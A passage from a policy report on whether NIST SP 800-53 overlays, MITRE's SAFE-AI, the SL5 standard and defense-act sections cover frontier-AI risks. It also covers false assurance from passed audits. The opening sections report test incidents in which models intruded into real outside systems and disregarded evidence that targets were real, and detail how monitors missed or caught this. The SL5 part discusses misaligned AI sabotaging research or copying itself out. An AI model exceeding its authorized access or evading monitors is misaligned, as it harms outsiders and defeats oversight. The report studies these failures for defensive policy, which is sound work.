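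Even here, the defaults might not have helped, because NIST includes SC-7(5) in its moderate and high baselines but not the low one. The exercises contained invented companies with invented data, so an official applying FIPS 199 in the usual way could have rated the environment low, since losing that information would hurt nobody. The danger came instead from what the agent could reach and do. An overlay could easily fix this by requiring SC-7(5) for every environment that runs a capable agent.

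Isolation won't work for every agent, because many need the internet to be useful. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during AISI's testing. Anthropic explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. There was therefore no boundary failure for a control to detect.

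The one failure the catalog does not name is the model's disregard of evidence that its surroundings were real. In one of several tests, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real system or a simulation. The copies judged that 79 percent came from a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognized signs of a real system in only about 1 percent of its actions.

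Anthropic then replayed the incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger signs that the target was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from 11 percent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 percent, about as often as before. Only an unmistakable statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and in 22 percent of the replays with that statement, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

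Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, described the target as a real company in its reasoning text, which models write as they work, but treated it as part of the exercise. Signs that the company was real made no difference. When Anthropic inserted a notice that access was not permitted, the model's rate of acting against the company fell from about 69 to 23 percent, and most of the remaining actions were reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator stopped the actions completely.

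These results bear on recommendation 1.3, the one without a reference. None of the four sets of instructions stated the limits of the exercise, so following 1.3 might well have helped, but it would not have been enough for Mythos 5. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when a reminder of the limits was the last thing in its input, and in 40 percent when the reminder came three turns earlier. An assessor could quickly confirm that the instructions contain the rule, but would learn little about whether an agent will still follow it ten hours into a task.

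Monitoring what a model does seems more promising than prescribing its attitudes, and the catalog already has a control for system monitoring, SI-4. Anthropic says that its new monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably catch the behavior seen in the incidents. A separate monitor that reviews records afterward flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

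An overlay rule that kept the model's reasoning from the monitor would have helped in that case but missed the internal research model. The same monitor caught that model only because it had written about the harm it was causing, and its actions alone raised no alarm. An overlay would do better to require regular trials of the monitor against realistic incidents than to fix what the monitor can see.

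Nobody has a good failure rate against which to set a limit, either. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had written, correctly in this case, that something about the situation was fake. The automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behavior. Anthropic does not know how often such conditions arise in real use, so nobody can use these figures to calculate a tolerable frequency, as engineers do in process safety.

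METR is to investigate the four incidents independently. Anthropic points out limits in its own experiments, including their reliance on AI graders and on edited transcripts that can't perfectly reproduce the original situation. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Someone who steals a model's weights takes a copy, so the developer still has the original and may not notice the theft. The thief can run the copy indefinitely, without the classifiers that the developer runs alongside its own service. Anyone who downloads published weights can do the same, but the developer can consider the consequences before publishing them.

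The theft of a model, like the leak of a medical record, cannot be undone. Unlike a stolen record, which can only reveal what it contains, a stolen model can do new work for whoever holds it.

Of the seven properties, this one fits the catalog best, because theft is a loss of confidentiality. Recommendation 1.4 in the October practices singles out routes by which agents could copy model weights or run a model without monitoring, and it cites two CSF outcomes. Agents are an unusual kind of thief for these controls to cover. Anthropic's four incidents show no sign of such theft, since the models stuck to their exercises.

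An assessor can test whether outsiders or agents can reach the weights, though nobody can be sure the weights weren't copied earlier. The weak point is the decision about residual risk, such as letting a system run with a known weakness until a repair deadline. That is reasonable when the fault only means a few weeks of higher risk. But if someone copies the weights during those weeks, repairing the fault on time doesn't undo the copying, and the people exposed to the copy had no say in the schedule.

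### Risk before release

Capable AI systems can do harm before they enter service. So can industrial plants, where accidents happen during tests and start-up. Assessors normally examine a system before it enters service, on the assumption that it can do little harm until then. All of the intrusions involving Anthropic's models took place in tests that the company regularly runs before release, and one of the models was for internal research. OpenAI found similar behavior during training when the files that models needed were missing, according to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*. The NSA says that control incidents can occur at any stage of development, testing or deployment.

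Tests of dangerous abilities may be riskier than ordinary use, because developers remove the safeguards to see what the model can do. Anthropic thinks the behavior in its incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the safeguards are on.

A control can cover this stage without much trouble. NIST's catalog applies to systems under development as well as finished ones, and an organization can treat a training cluster or test environment as a system that needs its own authorization. An overlay could require this. But the catalog can't make a private developer start the process before it has a product to sell, and a customer's assessment would normally begin with the product.

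Detection is harder because there is so much evidence and it stays inside the company. AI agents ran Anthropic's first search and missed the January incident. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found nothing else as severe. An outside assessor could not repeat it by reading samples, and would have to judge the method and rerun the search with full access. METR's agreement gave it wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, which both sides could agree to extend.

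### Harm that falls on outsiders

Harm to people who never chose the risk isn't unique to AI, since explosions and leaked records also cause it. This property matters because it makes the third question hard to answer in the operator's favor for most of the other properties. FIPS 199 tells agencies to count harm to individuals and to consider the overall national interest when rating impact. But the rating is based on the effects of losing the system's own information, and in the test intrusions the harmed organizations had no connection to the system an official would have rated.

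Assessors would also have trouble finding such harm in the operator's records. When Opus 4.7 entered the real company, its reasoning treated the company as part of the exercise, and only someone who knew the company existed could have seen the problem at a glance. The victims may be the best source of information, which is why recommendation 2.3 calls for channels for outside reports. Three of the ten October practices, all still voluntary, also deal with reporting after the fact: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

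Victims cannot always help either, since they may not know what happened. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected, but it discovered the January incident in August, so that victim was notified about seven months after the intrusion. A control could require notice within a set time after the operator learns of an incident, as many breach rules do, but an operator that searches its records late or poorly would still meet that deadline.

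## The overlays written for AI so far

By late 2026, four efforts had tried to build AI security onto existing control lists. NIST was writing a series of overlays for organizations that use or develop AI. MITRE, which keeps the ATLAS knowledge base, had published a guide for people who assess federal systems. A task force with members from the leading AI companies had drafted an overlay to protect models from the strongest states. Congress had told the Defense Department to extend the frameworks it already applies to contractors. All four start from SP 800-53 or related documents, but they differ widely in how much they change them.

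### NIST's project and its two names

NIST published a concept paper for its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project in August 2025. A month later, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) publicly presented the reasoning in *NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Project*. They expected the controls for AI to be largely similar to those for other software. Many organizations already use SP 800-53, and Pillitteri and Vassilev thought its controls were flexible enough for whatever is special about AI. Supporters of overlays make more or less the same argument, and NIST adopted it as a premise before writing an overlay that could test it.

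The project has five use cases, which NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes briefly:

- **Generative AI.** Staff use a language model for internal work such as summarizing documents, on the organization's own machines or a vendor's.
- **Predictive AI.** A model forecasts or classifies, for example to screen résumés or decide on loans.
- **A single agent.** An AI system takes actions toward a goal with limited human supervision.
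- **Multiple agents.** Several such systems coordinate their work.
- **AI developers.** Companies build and secure the models themselves.

Only the last of these is aimed at the companies that build frontier models. The others are for their customers.

In October 2026 NIST renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), after a September 29 executive order directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the agency has not changed its earlier documents, so the project now appears under both names. NIST's center for AI standards is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

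*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order changes the label but keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. In federal documents it now includes a program that ranks job applicants, so readers can't tell from the label whether a document concerns frontier models. The order doesn't apply to statutes, and agencies follow it unevenly. Giella found a State Department page that describes an initiative as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep the older term.

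### From attacks to controls

Each NIST overlay begins with a list of attacks from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, last revised in 2025. The taxonomy gives attacks identifiers and groups them largely by what the attacker wants. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data or the model so that the model learns the wrong thing. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a working model misjudges it. An attacker may also send a model many queries to reconstruct it or recover its training data, or hide instructions in text that a language model will read. For generative models, the taxonomy also covers users who get around restrictions on a model's output, so it includes some kinds of misuse.

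According to an annotated outline for a January workshop (NIST, 2026), the staff next link each attack to the SP 800-53 controls that could prevent or limit it. They identify which of those controls an organization should already have, assuming it has implemented the moderate baseline, and then tailor the selected controls to the use case.

Pillitteri and Vassilev used model poisoning to illustrate an earlier version of the method. They listed 11 controls that might help, including least privilege (AC-6), configuration change control (CM-3) and integrity checks on software (SI-7). The organization then compares this list with the controls it has in place. It might, for instance, already check that nobody has altered its programs but never have checked the files that hold its models. The overlay would prompt it to check those files too. This is a sensible use of a catalog, because it closes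 a gap with little effort, using a control that staff and assessors already understand.

The method starts from the taxonomy, which catalogs things that people do to AI systems or get them to do. It will therefore tend to miss agents that exceed their limits on their own, however carefully NIST follows it. Nobody had attacked Anthropic's models before the test intrusions, for example, so NIST would have had no attack to link to a control. NIST could add such events to the taxonomy. The practices it published with NSA and CISA in October 2026 already define them as control incidents, but the taxonomy came out more than a year earlier.

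The assumption about the moderate baseline is also open to question. It seems reasonable for a factory that uses AI to schedule repairs, but it applies to the whole series, including the volume for developers, and NIST's baselines don't account for the skilled, well-funded attackers who would most want to steal a frontier model. NIST says it will revisit the assumption and has asked for alternatives.

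### What the January outline changes

NIST plans five reports. The first, IR 8605, will explain the method, and volumes A to D will cover predictive AI, generative AI, developers and, last, agents, which caused the intrusions of 2026. NIST first aimed to issue a draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January it moved the date for the method and volume A to the third quarter of that fiscal year, which ended in June 2026, and said it would finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. The project page, updated on October 20, still listed only the concept paper and the January outline.

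The outline covers two business processes. In one, a company uses a model to predict when equipment will fail and schedule maintenance. In the other, an employer uses a model to screen résumés and updates it based on whether interviews and hires succeed. NIST worked out 11 controls as examples.

| Control | In the moderate baseline? | Main advice that NIST adds for AI |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, Least Privilege | Yes | Limit the access of models, data pipelines and AI agents as well as people |
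| CM-2, Baseline Configuration | Yes | Record AI components, such as machine learning libraries and model settings |
| CM-4, Impact Analyses | Yes | Check how even a minor change affects the model's behavior |
| RA-5, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning | Yes | Include machine learning software and model files |
| SA-11(2), Threat Modeling and Vulnerability Analyses | No | Track threats to the model, its data and the tools that built it |
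| SA-15(1), Quality Metrics | No | Measure resilience against known attacks |
| SA-15(8), Reuse of Threat and Vulnerability Information | No | Apply lessons from earlier AI deployments |
| SC-5(3), Detection and Monitoring | No | Watch for inputs or uncontrolled retraining that degrade the service |
| SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration | No | Test whether outsiders can extract training data or details of the model |
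| SI-3(8), Detect Unauthorized Commands | No | Look for system commands in the data the model takes in |
| SI-4(2), Automated Tools for Real-Time Analysis | Yes | Detect attempts to poison, evade or extract the model |

NIST changed the discussion section of all 11 controls and also filled in a blank for RA-5, but it rewrote none of the control statements. Discussion text is only advisory, so an organization could disregard the AI advice for ten of the controls and still pass.

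SA-15(1) requires developers to define quality metrics and provide evidence of meeting them. In the discussion section of the entry, NIST adds that it does not expect organizations to deploy models that miss their metrics. That placement makes it only a recommendation, whereas in the control statement it would have been a rule against releasing an inadequate model. The organization also chooses the metrics, and could choose ones that have nothing to do with attacks.

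RA-5 is the one case where an assessor would have something new to check. NIST filled in the scan frequency, requiring scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals the organization sets. An employer that retrained its résumé screener and didn't scan afterward would fail the control. But the scan would still look for flaws in software libraries, frameworks and similar components. NIST did not use RA-5 to require tests of what the model itself can do, though it might have been the most natural place in the catalog for such a requirement.

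The outline still adds more than advice. Six of the 11 are enhancements that the moderate baseline leaves out, and an organization that selected them would have to meet their original wording. Under SC-7(10), for example, it would have to prevent people from removing information from its systems and test whether they can. An assessor can verify that extra work. But NIST says that organizations will apply the controls as needed and that nobody has to use the overlays, so the effect depends on organizations selecting them.

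The résumé screener in the hiring example can also wrongly reject good applicants without any attack, and the organization, not those applicants, decides how much risk to accept. NIST touches on this under CM-4, warning that small changes might introduce bias. The 48 further controls it proposes for the overlay include several from the privacy family, such as consent. Those mainly cover what the employer does with applicants' data and would do little for someone the model has wrongly rejected.

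The examples in this outline show where NIST started more than how far an overlay could go, so it would be unfair to judge the whole project by them. NIST issued the outline to draw comments, and it asked reviewers to suggest controls that SP 800-53 lacks. The template for each control has a place for changes to the control's language. Predictive AI is also the least novel of the use cases.

For frontier AI, the volume for developers matters most. NIST proposed linking SP 800-53 to SP 800-218A, on secure development of generative models, and to the draft AI 800-1, on how developers can manage misuse of powerful models. This would extend the project to harm done by authorized users. As of January 2026, NIST described this mapping as "resources pending".

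### SAFE-AI and its column of residual risks

In April 2025, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) published MITRE's *SAFE-AI*, a guide for federal assessors, because NIST had not yet published guidance on securing AI systems. They feared that assessors who had worked only with traditional systems would overlook AI-specific threats. They listed 100 SP 800-53 controls that AI may affect and wrote interview questions to help assessors examine them. SAFE-AI is looser than a typical overlay, since it mostly helps people choose controls and ask about them, and its main content is a long table of threats.

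The table divides a system into four elements: the environment (networks, computing and storage), the AI platform (operating system and applications), the model, and the data. For each threat, it describes the concern and lists the relevant controls for each element, the residual risk, and the matching ATLAS technique.

One row covers "model exposure", in which an attacker might exploit a software flaw or weak access controls to steal the trained model or learn enough about its design to build an equivalent. Kressel and colleagues list 15 different controls for it across the four elements. Access enforcement (AC-3), least privilege (AC-6), limits on the use of external systems (AC-20) and protection of shared resources (SC-4) appear under every element, presumably because a model can leak from any of them. Others appear under only some elements. For example, tainting (planting data that helps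 an owner discover a theft, SI-20) appears only under the model.

The next column describes the remaining risks. People might learn how the model works from public documents such as academic papers, and sensitive information about it might get out through authorized channels in routine use. This row's ATLAS reference is to theft through the model's query interface. A customer who sends many questions and trains another model on the answers is an authorized user, so access controls that keep strangers out would not stop them.

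This column may be the most useful idea in SAFE-AI. Assessors normally report the controls that failed, but Kressel and colleagues also describe risks that remain when the controls work. For the threat that an attacker destroys or corrupts a model, they warn that access controls do not address insiders and that tampering could go unnoticed. An official who read this before signing would be less likely to assume a system is safe because no controls failed. But the entries don't estimate how likely or serious the remaining risks are, so they give an official little basis for deciding when a risk is too large.

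SAFE-AI also treats a model's training as a security problem. If a model learns from medical records, somebody may be able to extract them later with clever questions. Kressel and colleagues therefore say that anyone who changes a model by exposing it to sensitive information must treat the model itself as sensitive. An organization that classified only its databases could easily miss this, because ordinary programs don't usually absorb the data they process.

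The two mappings show that choosing controls for a threat depends heavily on judgment. For model poisoning, Kressel and colleagues list only one control, on supply chains (SR-3), although their description also recommends access controls and continual testing. NIST's presenters listed 11 for the same threat and indicated that there were more. Two organizations could each follow expert guidance on poisoning and end up with quite different protection.

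SAFE-AI changes how organizations prepare for an assessment, select controls and assess them. Kressel and colleagues consider the other steps of the Risk Management Framework largely unaffected, including the step in which an organization rates a system's impact, so the gap in FIPS 199 over harm from permitted use remains. SAFE-AI also excludes fairness, explainability and reliability as not directly related to security.

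### RAND's security levels and the SL5 standard

The most ambitious AI overlay so far concerns the theft of model weights. It builds on a 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the research organization RAND. As SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* summarizes it, RAND's researchers identified 38 ways to attack an AI developer and estimated how feasible each would be. They then defined five security levels by the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

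- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers who look for easy targets.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: the standard operations of leading state agencies.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable state agencies.

Unlike the impact levels in FIPS 199, a RAND level measures how strong an attacker the defenses can withstand. A developer could rate its systems as high impact, implement the entire high baseline and still be far from SL5.

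The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that began in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach the top level by 2028 or 2029. It published the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026. The acknowledgments include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but this does not imply their endorsement. The standard is designed for an attacker equivalent to 1,000 highly expert people who spend years on the operation with up to $1 billion. It is mainly meant for a company close to automating its own AI research, since that company's models would be worth stealing even if it never sold them.

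They give three reasons for writing an overlay on SP 800-53. The catalog is "battle-tested" and the standard choice for high-security organizations. Organizations that already use it can adopt an overlay easily. And an overlay shows readers what is new or different without restating the rest. These are good reasons, but they concern convenience and familiarity, not whether the catalog's concept of harm suits AI. That concept mostly does suit AI when the threat is theft by a foreign state.

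The web edition of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), updated in June, has 43 controls in ten families. They cover only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting. A company following the standard would keep its research network disconnected from all outside networks. "Weight enclaves" within that network would hold the most valuable models and run only code that staff have tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth would protect the weights even if the other defenses failed. In a hypothetical case, a thief inside an enclave would need more than seven months to send out a two-terabyte model at 100 kilobytes a second.

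The standard fills in the blanks in SP 800-53 more fully than NIST's outline does. AC-4 requires an organization to control the flow of information according to policies that it defines. Thiergart and colleagues specify that the company must hold all external data in an isolated staging area, admit only data that passes screening and quarantine the rest. An enhancement, AC-4(15), requires an organization to look for "unsanctioned information" and block its transfer. The standard defines such information as poisoning attempts, jailbreaks and other content meant to mislead a model. An assessor can therefore fail a company that ignores these requirements.

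This is probably the best demonstration that an overlay can turn a general control into a firm rule about AI. However, Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that reliably detecting such content is an unsolved research problem and that the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. An assessor could therefore confirm that a company screens its data without being able to say whether the screening would catch an attack by the kind of adversary the standard is for.

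The standard leaves NIST's control text unchanged and puts much of its own material under "supplemental guidance". Some of its strictest rules are there rather than in the blanks in NIST's controls, such as a ban on interactive coding inside weight enclaves. If assessors treated this section as they treat NIST's discussion sections, the ban would only be advice. A company serious about adopting the standard would do well to settle in advance whether the guidance is binding.

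Thiergart and colleagues also needed construction rules from outside SP 800-53, even to protect against theft. They took these from the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold classified information. The rules, which they say have no direct equivalent in SP 800-53, include continuous walls, floors and ceilings, soundproofing, and shielding against radio emissions.

The overlay describes a misaligned AI system, one that might sabotage research or copy itself out, as a distinct form of insider threat. It says this version "does not include mitigations specific to misaligned AI", though later versions probably will. It argues that defenses against states overlap substantially with those needed against misaligned AI. This is plausible for escape. A bandwidth limit works the same way whether a spy or a model is sending the data, and Anthropic's models, which broke into a stranger's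 server from a test environment, could hardly have done so without an outside connection. The argument is weaker for sabotage, because an agent that subtly spoils its assigned research may never need to cross a boundary and may have valid access to everything it touches.

Under the standard, the company itself designates which models need SL5 protection, and its chief security officer or site manager accredits the secure rooms. In *Open Questions*, the task force asks whether private self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. It also asks whether private vetting can be good enough without government involvement, since companies can't run the investigations that precede an official security clearance. On these points, even a strict voluntary overlay seems to depend on powers that only a government has.

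### Congress and the Pentagon's contractors

Two sections of the annual US defense act, which became law on December 18, 2025, could make some of this binding. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must cover threats including model tampering, data leaks, prompt injection, model extraction and jailbreaks, and it must adopt industry-recognized frameworks. The section also required the Secretary to report to Congress by August 31, 2026, on gaps in existing security and any further legal powers the department needs.

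U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), directs the Secretary to develop a physical security and cybersecurity framework for AI that the department acquires, and then to use the department's procurement rules to require contractors to follow it. The framework must extend the department's existing programs, such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), and draw on NIST's 800 series as far as feasible. Under CMMC, contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information show that they protect it, in some cases by assessing themselves and in others by hiring an accredited assessor. The middle of its three levels uses requirements that NIST derived largely from the moderate baseline of SP 800-53.

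For the most capable systems, Congress wanted more than the moderate baseline, so the strictest requirements under section 1513 must give protection similar to that of national security systems. The section covers a model's weights, source code, training data and evaluation software, so it also applies before release. It requires the Secretary to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, and to design additional requirements for all software where feasible, with AI-specific parts as needed. In effect, Congress chose to extend the catalogs instead of writing separate rules, at least for defense contractors.

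In section 1513, the U.S. Congress required a progress update within 180 days but set no deadline for the framework or the contract rule. Neither section requires the Pentagon to publish what it sends to Congress. Contractors have no new duty under section 1513 until the Secretary changes the procurement rules or takes a similar step. Even then, the duty would apply only to AI that the department acquires, so like FedRAMP it would miss a stronger model that the company had not sold to the government.

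### Where the overlays reach

| | For whom | What it protects | Distinctive properties it reaches | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's overlays (January 2026 outline) | Organizations that use predictive AI, with volumes for other users and developers to follow | The confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users | Partly trained behavior, through advice on changes to a model; partly theft | No, unless an agency, contract or law adopts them |
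| SAFE-AI | Assessors and security staff, mainly federal | Systems that contain AI, against attackers | Theft; partly trained behavior, through advice on testing | No |
| SL5 standard | Frontier AI companies | Weights, research secrets, and what goes into and comes out of models | Theft; harm before release; agents that exceed their limits, only where the defenses overlap | No |
| Section 1512 | The Defense Department | Its AI systems and models | Theft; partly misuse, through jailbreaks | Yes, the department |
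| Section 1513 | Defense contractors | AI that the department acquires and its components | Theft, including before release | Contractors, once procurement rules change |

Theft is the only problem that all of these efforts address. None yet requires developers to find out what a model can do, though an authorized user or an agent could turn those capabilities against outsiders. This seems to be mostly because of where each effort started. NIST and MITRE worked from lists of attacks, and the SL5 Task Force worked from a description of the attacker. Each then found controls that would stop the attackers.

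NIST could start an overlay from control incidents instead, linking them to SP 800-53 controls just as it links attacks. The planned volumes on developers and agents would be the obvious place to do this. Where the catalog has no suitable control, NIST could use the new ones it has invited people to propose.

Making such an overlay binding would be harder. Among these efforts, Section 1513 offers the most direct way to turn an overlay into a duty for private companies, but it requires the Secretary to match the level of security to the risk that someone will steal a system or tamper with it. A Pentagon that favored the overlay could cite the section's broader aim of reducing risks from the department's use of AI. A contractor could reply, with some justification, that Congress's standard does not cover an agent that nobody has stolen or tampered with.

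## When a passed assessment gives false assurance

None of the overlays written for AI so far requires a developer to find out what its model can do. A company could adopt all of them and pass an honest, accurate assessment with a model that would readily help a customer break into a stranger's network. Anyone who took the assessors' report to mean that the model was safe would be wrong.

A passed assessment gives false assurance when it leaves a reader more confident than the result justifies. This depends on the reader as much as on the report. A security chief may know that a certificate covers only the billing system, while a customer assumes it covers the whole company. A later breach doesn't prove that the assurance was false, because a careful reader may have expected some risk to remain.

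### Why a pass can mislead

At least five things can make a pass look better than it is, and each needs a different repair.

- No control addresses the risk. An assessor who works through the catalog's access controls never asks which answers a chatbot should give an authorized user. Somebody has to write a new control.
- The control exists only on paper. The policy tells staff to review the logs every week, and nobody does. Assessors need evidence from the running system, which is what FedRAMP 20x tries to collect.
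- The control works, but against a different threat. Access rules can stop strangers from stealing a model but not customers from imitating it.
- The result has gone stale. Assessors test the model in March, and the developer retrains it in April.
- The assessor depends on the company. Microsoft, for instance, hired the firms that assessed GCC High.

The causes can reinforce each other. An assessor who wants to keep a client, for example, is less likely to ask whether anyone reads the logs. Overlays can supply missing controls and require fresh tests, but they don't change who hires the assessor.

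### What a pass is worth

How much assurance a pass gives depends on how well the assessor can find flaws. As an invented example, suppose that 200 of 1,000 systems have a serious flaw and that sound systems always pass.

| | Auditors catch 90% of flaws | Auditors catch 5% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed systems that fail | 180 | 10 |
| Flawed systems that pass | 20 | 190 |
| Sound systems that pass | 800 | 800 |
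| Flawed share of the systems that pass | 20 of 820, or 2.4% | 190 of 990, or 19.2% |

Before the audit, a buyer who picked a system at random had a 20% chance of getting a flawed one. A pass from the better auditors cuts that chance to 2.4%. The buyer learns almost nothing from a pass by the weaker auditors, which cuts it only to 19.2%. In general, if a share *f* of systems is flawed and auditors catch a share *c* of the flaws, the flawed share among those that pass is *f*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *fc*).

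The two certificates would look the same. The weaker auditors could even cite the ten flawed systems they caught as proof that they do their job, and those ten findings would be correct.

An audit also catches some kinds of flaws more often than others. The same team might find 90% of unpatched servers but 5% of models that will ignore their operator's limits. A buyer who has had years of good experience with these audits, but only for ordinary software, could easily trust them just as much for an AI model.

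A good audit can also give false assurance once it is out of date. If updates introduce flaws into one in ten of the sound systems over the following year, 100 of the 820 systems that passed will then be flawed, or about 12%.

If only 1% of systems had been flawed, a pass from the weaker auditors would leave the buyer with about a 0.95% risk of having a flawed system. The buyer would be right to feel fairly safe, but the audit would barely have lowered the risk. For capable AI, people disagree about how common serious flaws are, and auditors' catch rates are mostly unknown. An assessment body could estimate its own catch rate by planting flaws and counting how many its auditors find.

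### Flaws inside the standards

*Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) examines what could still go wrong at an organization that follows a security standard perfectly. It covers three US standards: the tax agency's rules for protecting federal tax information (IRS Publication 1075), the card industry's rules for businesses that handle payment cards (PCI DSS), and one of NERC's cybersecurity standards for the electric grid (CIP 007-6). At least three researchers read each standard line by line and recorded every provision that could leave a compliant organization insecure. They dropped any concern they could not all agree on, which left 148.

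Four outside experts then checked 49 of these concerns. They marked a concern as confirmed if they had seen the problem themselves, and as plausible if they had not but thought it could arise elsewhere.

| Standard | Controls | Concerns | Checked | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| PCI DSS | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
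| NERC CIP 007-6 | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Experts confirmed 36 of the 49 reported gaps, but almost all of the confirmed gaps were in the tax and card standards. The grid expert confirmed only one. That expert had helped write the NERC standards, which may have encouraged leniency, but also pointed out, reasonably, that other NERC standards cover some of the gaps and that the researchers had read each document in isolation.

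Some of the concerns are omissions, such as the tax standard letting technicians restore a backup without checking whether an attacker has tampered with it. Others involve bad incentives. The card standard had assessors examine certain automated monitoring only if a company used it, so a company could avoid failing that check by not using the monitoring. Stevens and colleagues rated this a low risk, but a similar rule for AI could discourage developers from running optional tests.

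Of the 81 concerns in the tax standard, 40 were in a section copied from older versions of SP 800-53. The section still required staff to change their passwords at fixed intervals, which encourages people to write them down. NIST had since updated its catalog twice, but organizations that handle tax data still had to follow the old copy. A law that copied the text of an AI overlay, instead of referring to the current version, could create the same problem.

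The researchers read the standards literally because auditors do. All four experts had seen auditors use them as line-by-line checklists, although NIST says they were not intended for that.

The four experts in the study were volunteers who saw a selection of concerns weighted toward the most serious, and nobody counted breaches. The study shows that an organization can comply perfectly and still have serious weaknesses. It doesn't show how often those weaknesses lead to harm, or that organizations would be safer without the standards. New York City's cybersecurity agency, where two of the experts worked, had already removed some of the problems by adding defenses beyond the tax standard.

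Stevens and colleagues also had trouble finding anyone to report the flaws to. They contacted the IRS nine times and received only automated replies. The organizations that track software vulnerabilities replied that flaws in a compliance document were outside their remit. The card industry changed one provision. Unlike a software flaw, which usually gets an identifying number and a patch, a flaw in a checklist may persist at every organization that follows it.

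### The claim that one AI framework misses 69% of risks

In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), five researchers and four industry experts applied a similar method to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a toolkit on AI and data protection from Britain's privacy regulator, and ALTAI, the European Commission's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. They recorded 136 security concerns, with 78 in the NIST framework, 30 in the British toolkit and 28 in ALTAI.

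The paper reports that the NIST framework "leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed". But it defines this figure as the share of the researchers' concerns that they rated high or extremely high, so the figure isn't measured against any list of the risks that AI poses. A better framework could therefore get a worse score. A framework with a single serious concern and no others would score 100%, while one with ten serious concerns and ten minor ones would score 50%.

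The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. The discussion gives the NIST framework 56.41% on the same measure, but the researchers' counts of serious concerns, 49 out of 78, give about 63%. The same calculation gives 63% for the British toolkit and 61% for ALTAI, where the paper reports 80% and 75%. By this calculation, the three frameworks score nearly the same. One table swaps the rows for NIST and ALTAI.

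The individual concerns are more useful than the percentages. For example, the researchers point out that the NIST framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, so two developers could follow it and do very different things. But the researchers acknowledge that neither the British toolkit nor ALTAI was designed as a security standard. None of the three is a control catalog either, so the audit is weak evidence about overlays, which can at least define such terms.

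### Whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches

If certificates meant much, certified companies should suffer fewer breaches than similar uncertified ones. The public evidence for this is poor. PECB's *No ISO 27001 Certified Companies Among Largest Data Breaches 2014-2015* makes the claim in its title, but PECB is a certification body and has an interest in the answer. A survey it cites implies that only about 24,000 companies worldwide were certified in 2014. With so few, a short list of very large breaches might include none of them by chance.

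Counting reported breaches can mislead in the other direction. S&P Global found that companies that disclosed a breach had higher average security scores than companies that reported having none, and that companies that published nothing about breaches scored much lower still. Careful companies may detect and admit more breaches. A fair study would have to follow similar certified and uncertified companies from before certification to after it, and look equally hard for breaches in both groups.

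Researchers have more often studied how a certificate benefits its holder. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 announcements of ISO 27001 certification and found that share prices rose. Mirtsch, Pohlisch and Blind (2025) analyzed certification in 128 countries from 2006 to 2017. Their results suggest that companies use certification as a signal, especially where regulation is weaker. A company would therefore have a reason to get certified even if certification did not improve its security.

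Certified companies get breached, and even good auditors let some flawed systems through. Stevens and colleagues recount that auditors certified the retailer Target against the card standard in September 2013, and Target suffered a massive breach that November. We can't tell from the dates alone whether the standard had a gap, the auditors missed something, or Target changed its systems afterward.

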